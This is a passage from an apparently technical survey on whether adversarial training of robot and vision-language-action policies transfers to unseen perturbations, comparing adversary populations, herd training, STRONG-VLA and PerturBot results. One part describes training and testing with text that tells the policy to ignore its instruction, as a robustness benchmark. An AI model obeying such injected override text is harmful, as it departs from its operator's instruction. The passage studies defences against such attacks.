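*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) defines three kinds of error that hardening can introduce. A transient error affects a single input, while the controller responds correctly to all nearby inputs. A conditional error affects a region of inputs, such as those near an obstacle. A systematic error affects all inputs.

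The researchers tested a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network chose its movements from laser measurements of the distance to surrounding objects. They hardened this network with a rule against driving forward when something was less than 20 cm ahead, at three levels of strictness. The training method computed a bound on the worst case, so the rule came with a guarantee. Without this hardening, an attack could make the network drive the robot forward with a large object 10 cm away.

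On the real robot, the ordinary network completed all seven test courses, and the hardened networks completed five, four and none as the rule became stricter. The two networks hardened with milder rules failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered, so these were conditional errors. Feedback is unlikely to correct them, because the robot makes the same wrong choice whenever it returns to the same place.

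A second network recognised hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 1 step on the 256-step colour scale left the number of harmful mistakes at two. With changes of up to 2 steps, the number rose to 18, spread across all seven scenarios. The researchers classify these as transient errors. Feedback can often correct a transient steering error at the next image. Here, however, one misread gesture could switch the robot on or off, and the robot would stay that way after the error had passed.

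Lechner and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the average error is at least as high outside the region the safety rule covers as inside it. This compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't prove that hardening increased the error outside the region. In their experiments, hardening mainly harmed nominal performance rather than performance under a second family of perturbations.

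The follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), includes a test in conditions absent from the training data. The researchers trained networks to steer a car from camera images recorded in summer and winter, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial changes to the pixels. They then had the networks drive in a simulator under four conditions, two of which were new: autumn and night. Adversarial training made every type of network drive much worse in the new conditions, particularly in autumn. The networks that drove best across all four conditions had ordinary training.

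This result is strong evidence that hardening a policy against one family of perturbations can harm it against another even when the policy gets feedback, because the car received new images as it moved and could correct its steering. However, the networks had learned from recordings of a human driver and had never practised recovering from their own mistakes. Adversarial training with large budgets also made driving unsafe in summer and winter, so part of the harm in autumn was a general loss of skill.

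The follow-up also tested whether larger networks lose less accuracy when hardened. The table gives accuracy on new, unaltered gesture images for three vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The hardened versions were trained with the largest budget and an additional technique that disturbs the network's weights.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
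| 22 million | 94.1% | 66.6% |
| 86 million | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| 304 million | 85.9% | 88.9% |

The drop in performance disappeared in the largest transformer, which suggests that limited capacity caused much of it. But with the same hardening, three convolutional networks of 24 to 58 million parameters all fell to between 41% and 42%. Enlarging the laser-based controller from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised its accuracy under the strictest safety rule only from 51.8% to 53.9%. That rule may conflict with the demonstrations in a way that more capacity can't fix, or the training method may be too conservative.

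OpenVLA and π0 are more than ten times the size of the largest transformer in these tests, so a lack of capacity is less likely to cause trade-offs in them. However, their tasks are also much harder.

### Narrow fit to the adversary

The perturbations an adversary finds often share a feature that comes from its search method. A policy that learns to resist that feature should do well against replayed perturbations and new runs of the same search, but poorly against a different search, even one within the same family and budget. The patch-hardened OpenVLA's failure against AGSD fits this prediction.

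Tramèr and Boneh found one way that training against one family of perturbations can make a network appear to resist another. They studied networks that read handwritten digits, in images where most pixels are black. Training against small changes to every pixel taught a network to ignore brightness below a threshold, which worked well against such changes. The network also appeared to resist attacks that made larger changes to a few pixels, because those attacks relied on gradients. Brightening a black pixel has no effect until its brightness passes the threshold, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the attack.

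Searches that used no gradients broke the defence easily. Against the full set of L2 attacks, the hardened network was 11.3% accurate, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary one. Its robustness had seemed to transfer mostly because the gradient-based search was weak. A robot policy could seem robust for the same reason if its actions stopped responding smoothly to changes in its camera image. Feedback wouldn't necessarily help, since a patch that stays in view can cause errors at every step.

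Narrow fit explains why a defence may fail to transfer, but not why the defence would make a policy worse than before. It also can't explain large gains against families of perturbations that the adversary never produced, such as the humanoid's better performance on sand, gravel and grass.

### How to tell the explanations apart

It is most useful to compare how the hardened policy and an otherwise identical control behave from the same starting states. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) uses this kind of pairing for single and combined perturbations of VLAs, with identical initial states and matched perturbation values. This approach could distinguish between the four explanations if researchers also varied what happens after the starting states.

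| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | Start both policies in states that preceded failures under the held-out family, with no perturbation acting | The hardened policy recovers more often |
| Discarded information | Give both policies an undisturbed task that requires the suspect signal | The hardened policy does much worse, but only on tasks that need the signal |
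| Conflicting demands | Train policies of increasing size on both families | None does as well on both as the policies specialised for each |
| Narrow fit | Attack both policies with a different search in the original perturbation set | Most of the hardened policy's advantage disappears |

For example, neither shared failure nor narrow fit would explain why the adversarially trained cars drove worse in autumn. Researchers could choose between the other two explanations by adding autumn images to the adversarial training. If a network of the same size then drove well in autumn and still resisted the pixel attacks, the original training had probably discarded information that the network could have kept. If even much larger networks drove better in autumn only by becoming less resistant to the attacks, a conflict between the two demands would be more likely.

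## Training against several adversaries and several families

A policy that fits one adversary too narrowly might do better after training against several adversaries or several families of perturbations. Wider training could enlarge U, so that the robot meets fewer unseen perturbations, or it could make the policy better at handling perturbations still outside U. Only the second effect is transfer, and many experiments do not separate the two effects.

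### Several adversaries from one family

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give an example of why one adversary may not be enough. A robot learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on one direction, the robot learns to lean into that wind and may become unstable when the wind stops. With several adversaries, some can push from each side, so the robot has to learn a gait that withstands both.

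One method starts several adversaries from different random network weights and picks one at random for each episode. That adversary adds its own command, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, to every motor command. The robot's policy learns from all the episodes, while each adversary learns only from those it took part in. The training does not reward the adversaries for differing from one another.

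The researchers then swapped adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against the others, even though the family and budget were the same. Policies trained against three adversaries generally did well against all of them. However, those adversaries may have been weaker, and the attacks were not adaptive, because none of the adversaries had trained against the policy it was attacking.

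A second test changed the friction of individual body parts, which no adversary had done. The table gives average rewards over eight such changes. The last column is for domain randomization over the robot's mass and friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
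| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Moving from one adversary to three helped the Hopper a lot, the HalfCheetah somewhat and the Ant hardly at all. These gains are evidence of transfer to another family of perturbations, but the researchers had chosen their training settings by testing policies on other changes in mass and friction, so that family had already influenced the training.

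Domain randomization did best on two robots but failed on the HalfCheetah. For that robot, it sampled friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value, and the policy learned to do well on slippery floors by sacrificing performance on other floors. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on the HalfCheetah too. The main advantage of training against adversaries was that nobody had to choose this range.

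### Training on the worst few

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, a different group from the one behind HyperSim, argue that averaging over all the adversaries gives the worst cases too little weight. Their method keeps a herd of m adversaries. In each round, it estimates the policy's return against every adversary and retrains only the k most harmful ones. It then ranks the adversaries again and trains the policy on episodes against the new worst k. The objective is

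$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u_1,\dots,u_m \in U}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W_k} J(\pi, u_i)$$

where W_k contains the k adversaries against which the policy does worst.

Dong and colleagues prove that for k = 1 this problem has the same solutions as the problem with a single adversary. With a perfect search, the same holds for any k, because all the adversaries could choose the worst perturbation and the average would equal the minimum. A herd therefore doesn't enlarge U or change which policy is ideal. It can help only because real searches are imperfect, and several together are less likely than one to miss a weakness.

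A second theorem estimates how many adversaries this takes. If adversaries are drawn at random and 1% of draws come close enough to the worst case for a given policy, a herd needs 299 adversaries for a 95% chance of including at least one of these. In practice nobody knows how to draw adversaries from near the worst case, so the method trains them instead.

The researchers tested each finished policy with an adaptive attack, training new adversaries against it from ten random starting points. The table gives normalized returns without a disturbance, then against the most damaging new adversary.

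| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Average over a population | Worst few of a herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

The herd's advantage is larger under attack than in normal conditions on all three robots, so better walking can explain only part of it. The new adversaries push on the same body parts as the old ones, so this tests robustness inside U. The herd also clearly did better than the other methods on the Hopper and the HalfCheetah when Dong and colleagues varied mass and friction, which they had kept fixed in training.

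### How many opponents are enough

Vinitsky and colleagues found that in their Hopper experiments, robustness to changed friction rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then generally declined. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less training. They suspect this caused the decline but didn't confirm it.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, avoided this problem by training every opponent for as long as the policy. They studied two simple games instead of robots. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players try to hit each other with a beam, a new adversary needed nearly twice as many training steps to beat a policy trained with 80 opponents as to beat one trained only against itself. Training with 80 opponents took about 80 times as much computation, and adversaries that kept training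 still beat the policy on average.

In the other game, Simple Push, one player must infer from the other's behaviour which of two landmarks is the target. Training against two opponents made the policy much more robust than self-play did, but training against 16 worked no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed may depend mostly on how many broad strategies a game allows. By that reasoning, a few adversaries might be enough to prepare a robot for pushes on its foot, but a robot working in a cluttered kitchen might need many more.

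### Text and image perturbations in one training run

Training against more adversaries searches the same U more thoroughly, while training on more families of perturbations enlarges U. *STRONG-VLA* describes a method that enlarges U. The researchers used 28 types of perturbation, 12 for the instruction and 16 for the camera image. They trained on 19 of these and kept nine for evaluation only. The method draws perturbations at random instead of searching for the worst ones, so it is a form of domain randomization.

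Most perturbation types have a difficulty score between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of characters corrupted or of the image hidden. Training begins with text perturbations and moves on to images. For each channel, the maximum difficulty and the share of perturbed examples rise over three phases. After 50,000 steps of this, the policy trains for 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate. The researchers added this stage because training on clean data teaches the policy to attend to fine detail, while training on perturbed data teaches it to ignore some of it.

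The reported gains on trained and held-out types are, respectively, 12.60 and 7.77 points for OpenVLA, 14.48 and 13.81 for OpenVLA-OFT, and 16.49 and 5.58 for π0. These figures combine very different results for text and images, although together they suggest broad transfer. The next table gives the average of the gains for individual types, in points, separately for text and images.

| Model | Text, trained | Text, held out | Image, trained | Image, held out |
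|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 20.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 36.5 | 26.4 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| π0 | 33.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

Nearly all the gain on held-out types comes from text. The 7.77 points for OpenVLA also don't match the individual results, which average 6.1 points over the nine held-out types.

### How new the held-out types were

The four held-out image types use the same kinds of random noise as the training, except that the noise changes from frame to frame. OpenVLA acts on one image at a time, so this is hardly a new perturbation for it. The gain from retraining was still close to zero because the noise had barely lowered success rates in the first place. Before retraining, OpenVLA succeeded 68.6% of the time with this noise and 70.3% without it, and π0 did slightly better with the noise (91.4%) than without (89.8%). The researchers conclude that robustness to unseen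 image perturbations remains limited, but this test couldn't have revealed much transfer even if there had been some.

Two of the five held-out text types are also very mild. They make changes such as replacing "in" with "into" or "basket" with "container", and no model gained more than 5 points on them. A third type repeats the instruction. The other two put a description of irrelevant objects or of the surroundings before the instruction, and these harmed performance far more. The table compares them with a type used in training that puts a command to ignore the instruction before it.

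| Text before the instruction | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading command (trained) | 54.0% → 69.5% | 1.5% → 86.3% | 52.5% → 87.5% |
| Irrelevant objects (held out) | 17.5% → 32.5% | 2.3% → 63.5% | 3.0% → 23.3% |
| Surroundings (held out) | 24.8% → 51.8% | 1.8% → 70.0% | 2.3% → 18.0% |

This is clear transfer, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, but the new perturbation is similar to those used in training. Training had already put commands and random characters in front of the instruction, and the policies had learned to follow an instruction that came after unrelated text. π0 learned to do this with the command used in training but still failed about four times in five when the extra text described the scene.

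The training also did not protect OpenVLA against much stronger noise. Under the intense pixel noise used to compare the method with others, OpenVLA's success rate was 0.8% before retraining and 1.0% after. The policy of Guo and colleagues reached 60.9%, which *STRONG-VLA* attributes to the stronger noise in that policy's training.

The results for combined perturbations are more encouraging. The policies were trained with one perturbation at a time, but some tests paired a text perturbation with an image perturbation. With random characters after the instruction and part of the image hidden, retraining raised π0's success rate from 39.8% to 84.5%. The product rule predicts 88.5%, based on the retrained policy's success under each perturbation alone. OpenVLA's rate rose from 6.0% to 32.8%, compared with a prediction of 37.5%. Training on perturbations separately can therefore prepare a policy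 to handle them together, at least when one affects the text and the other affects the image.

The elaborate schedule accounts for only a small part of these gains. Mixing clean and perturbed data in a single stage raised OpenVLA's success under held-out text perturbations from 44.9% to 52.7%, compared with 55.8% for the full method. The variety of the data seems to account for most of the improvement, although the experiment lacked a control policy trained for the same number of extra steps on clean data.

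### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A larger U may include perturbations that make the task impossible, so it is not always better. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot can recover even if an attack hides nearly everything from its sensors. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing almost impossible, however long the robot trains. A single fixed budget is therefore too weak in some places or too strong in others.

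Their method adjusts the strength of the attack to the robot's situation. Let Q₀ be the highest return the robot can still achieve without an attack, given its state and action, and Q_worst the highest return under the worst attack in U. An attack is allowed only if it leaves an achievable return Q that satisfies

$$Q \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_0 - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

For instance, if Q₀ = 100, Q_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, a return of at least 68 must still be achievable. Nobody knows the best achievable returns for a neural network policy, so the method estimates them with a slightly older copy of the policy. A second network predicts the return at 40 attack strengths, and the method finds the largest strength that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit, so training covers a range of strengths.

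Schott and colleagues tested adversarial training on a HalfCheetah with falsified observations. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Training with strengths drawn uniformly at random gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still at every strength tested, including no attack. The experiments covered one robot, with three training runs per setting. They mainly varied the strength of a familiar attack, so they show that a policy can learn to handle a wide range of strengths but don't show whether it can handle a new family of attacks.

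### Adding families one at a time

If wider training builds general robustness, each added family should also reduce failures that it doesn't directly address. *PerturBot* comes close to measuring this on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5. The task was to put a named object into a named container. The researchers trained policies with every combination of three additions to the data. One inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's view, another makes the instructions more detailed, and the third adds relabelled pieces of random and failed movements.

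Success rose from 42% with no additions to between 52% and 56% with one, between 64% and 68% with two, and 84% with all three. Separate tests for two specific failures show where this apparently steady growth came from. In one test, an object near the wrist camera could draw the arm away from its target. In the other, the gripper closed on nothing, and the robot was not supposed to lift. The table gives the failure rates.

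| Additions to the training data | Reached for the distracting object | Lifted an empty gripper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 82% |
| One that doesn't target this failure | 62–64% | 78–80% |
| Both that don't target this failure | 58% | 76% |
| Only the one that targets it | 36% | 44% |
| All three | 20% | 24% |

The two unrelated additions together reduced the rate of each failure by 10 points or less, while the matching addition alone reduced it by more than 30. With 50 trials per test, the smaller reductions could be due to chance. Overall success grew mainly because the policies had trained for more of the problems that come up in the task. Still, the additions reinforced one another, since failures were rarest when the matching addition was combined with the other two.

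A simulated test with 50 two-armed tasks gave a similar result. The policies trained only in clean scenes and were tested in scenes with random textures, lighting, clutter, table heights and wording. The policy with all three additions succeeded 58.2% of the time. Leaving out the distracting objects, the addition most similar to the new clutter, lowered this to 49.8%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than 3 percentage points.

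Three families are too few to estimate how robustness would grow with ten or fifty. A better estimate would require training policies on many random selections of families of each size, then testing them on families that none of the policies had trained on.

### Adjusting to a disturbance while it happens

A policy could also need less preparation if it could detect a new disturbance at run time and adjust its behaviour. The policies of Vinitsky and colleagues have no memory, so they can't identify which adversary they are facing. The researchers suggest that learning to do so might improve transfer. Force feedback, as in *ADAPT*, could also make such adjustment easier.

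Current VLAs seem to make limited use of new information. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared policies that kept receiving new camera images after a disturbance with policies that received only the last image from before it. When the target object moved during the task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with new images and 0% without them. Providing new images more often didn't solve the problem. Across five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6% when policies received a new image after each full chunk of actions, 24.1% when they received one after half a chunk, and 19.2% after an eighth.

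The same researchers tried three simple responses to a disturbance. Moving the arm back to where it had been made little difference to four of the five policies, and replaying actions from an undisturbed run lowered every policy's average success. Pausing appeared to help four policies, with gains of 19 to 28 points, but it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 16 points.

The gains from pausing are difficult to interpret. Pausing raised Cosmos Policy to 98.2%, slightly above its 97.5% with no disturbance. A pause can help if a camera fails briefly, but an object that has moved doesn't return to its place while the robot waits. The pause may have prevented or shortened some disturbances in the test. Even if the gains are real, a robot would first have to detect that something had gone wrong, and in the experiment this was done for it.

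### Costs, and the case for varied data

Training against a wider range of perturbations can reduce performance in normal conditions only slightly. The *STRONG-VLA* method lowered success without perturbations by 1.0 point for OpenVLA and 0.8 for OpenVLA-OFT, and raised it by 2.8 for π0. But Dong and colleagues found that averaging over a population of adversaries cut the Walker's return without perturbations from 0.85 to 0.43.

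The computation required depends on how the adversaries share the training. A population that divides a fixed number of episodes takes no longer to train than one adversary, and Vinitsky and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole study would cost about $100. Training every opponent fully multiplies the computation by roughly the number of opponents. Training with a herd requires running the policy against every adversary twice per round just to rank them.

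Training on varied data without an adversary often takes less computation because it needs no repeated search, and in several of these experiments it provided most of the benefit. Fei and colleagues also link diverse training data to robustness across several kinds of change. The results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are consistent with this. π0.5, which was trained on varied data, averaged 66.7% under static changes and 73.8% under runtime changes, compared with 55% to 56% and 60% to 62% for two policies designed specifically for robustness. The policies differ in more than their data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

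In the *PerturBot* experiments, varying the data helped more than adding ordinary demonstrations. Doubling the ordinary demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 raised success only from 42% to 48%. Training with the three additions reached 48% with 125 demonstrations, although it also required failed runs, random movements and detailed captions.

The variations also have to be well chosen. Guo and colleagues got much better results by choosing perturbations automatically than by choosing them at random, and retraining on LIBERO-Plus brought no average gain on the newer suite. In the *PerturBot* experiments, training with distracting objects placed anywhere in the wrist camera's view, including in the gripper's path, gave 40% success, no better than adding nothing. The recorded movement would have run into some of those objects, so the training data no longer showed the right action.
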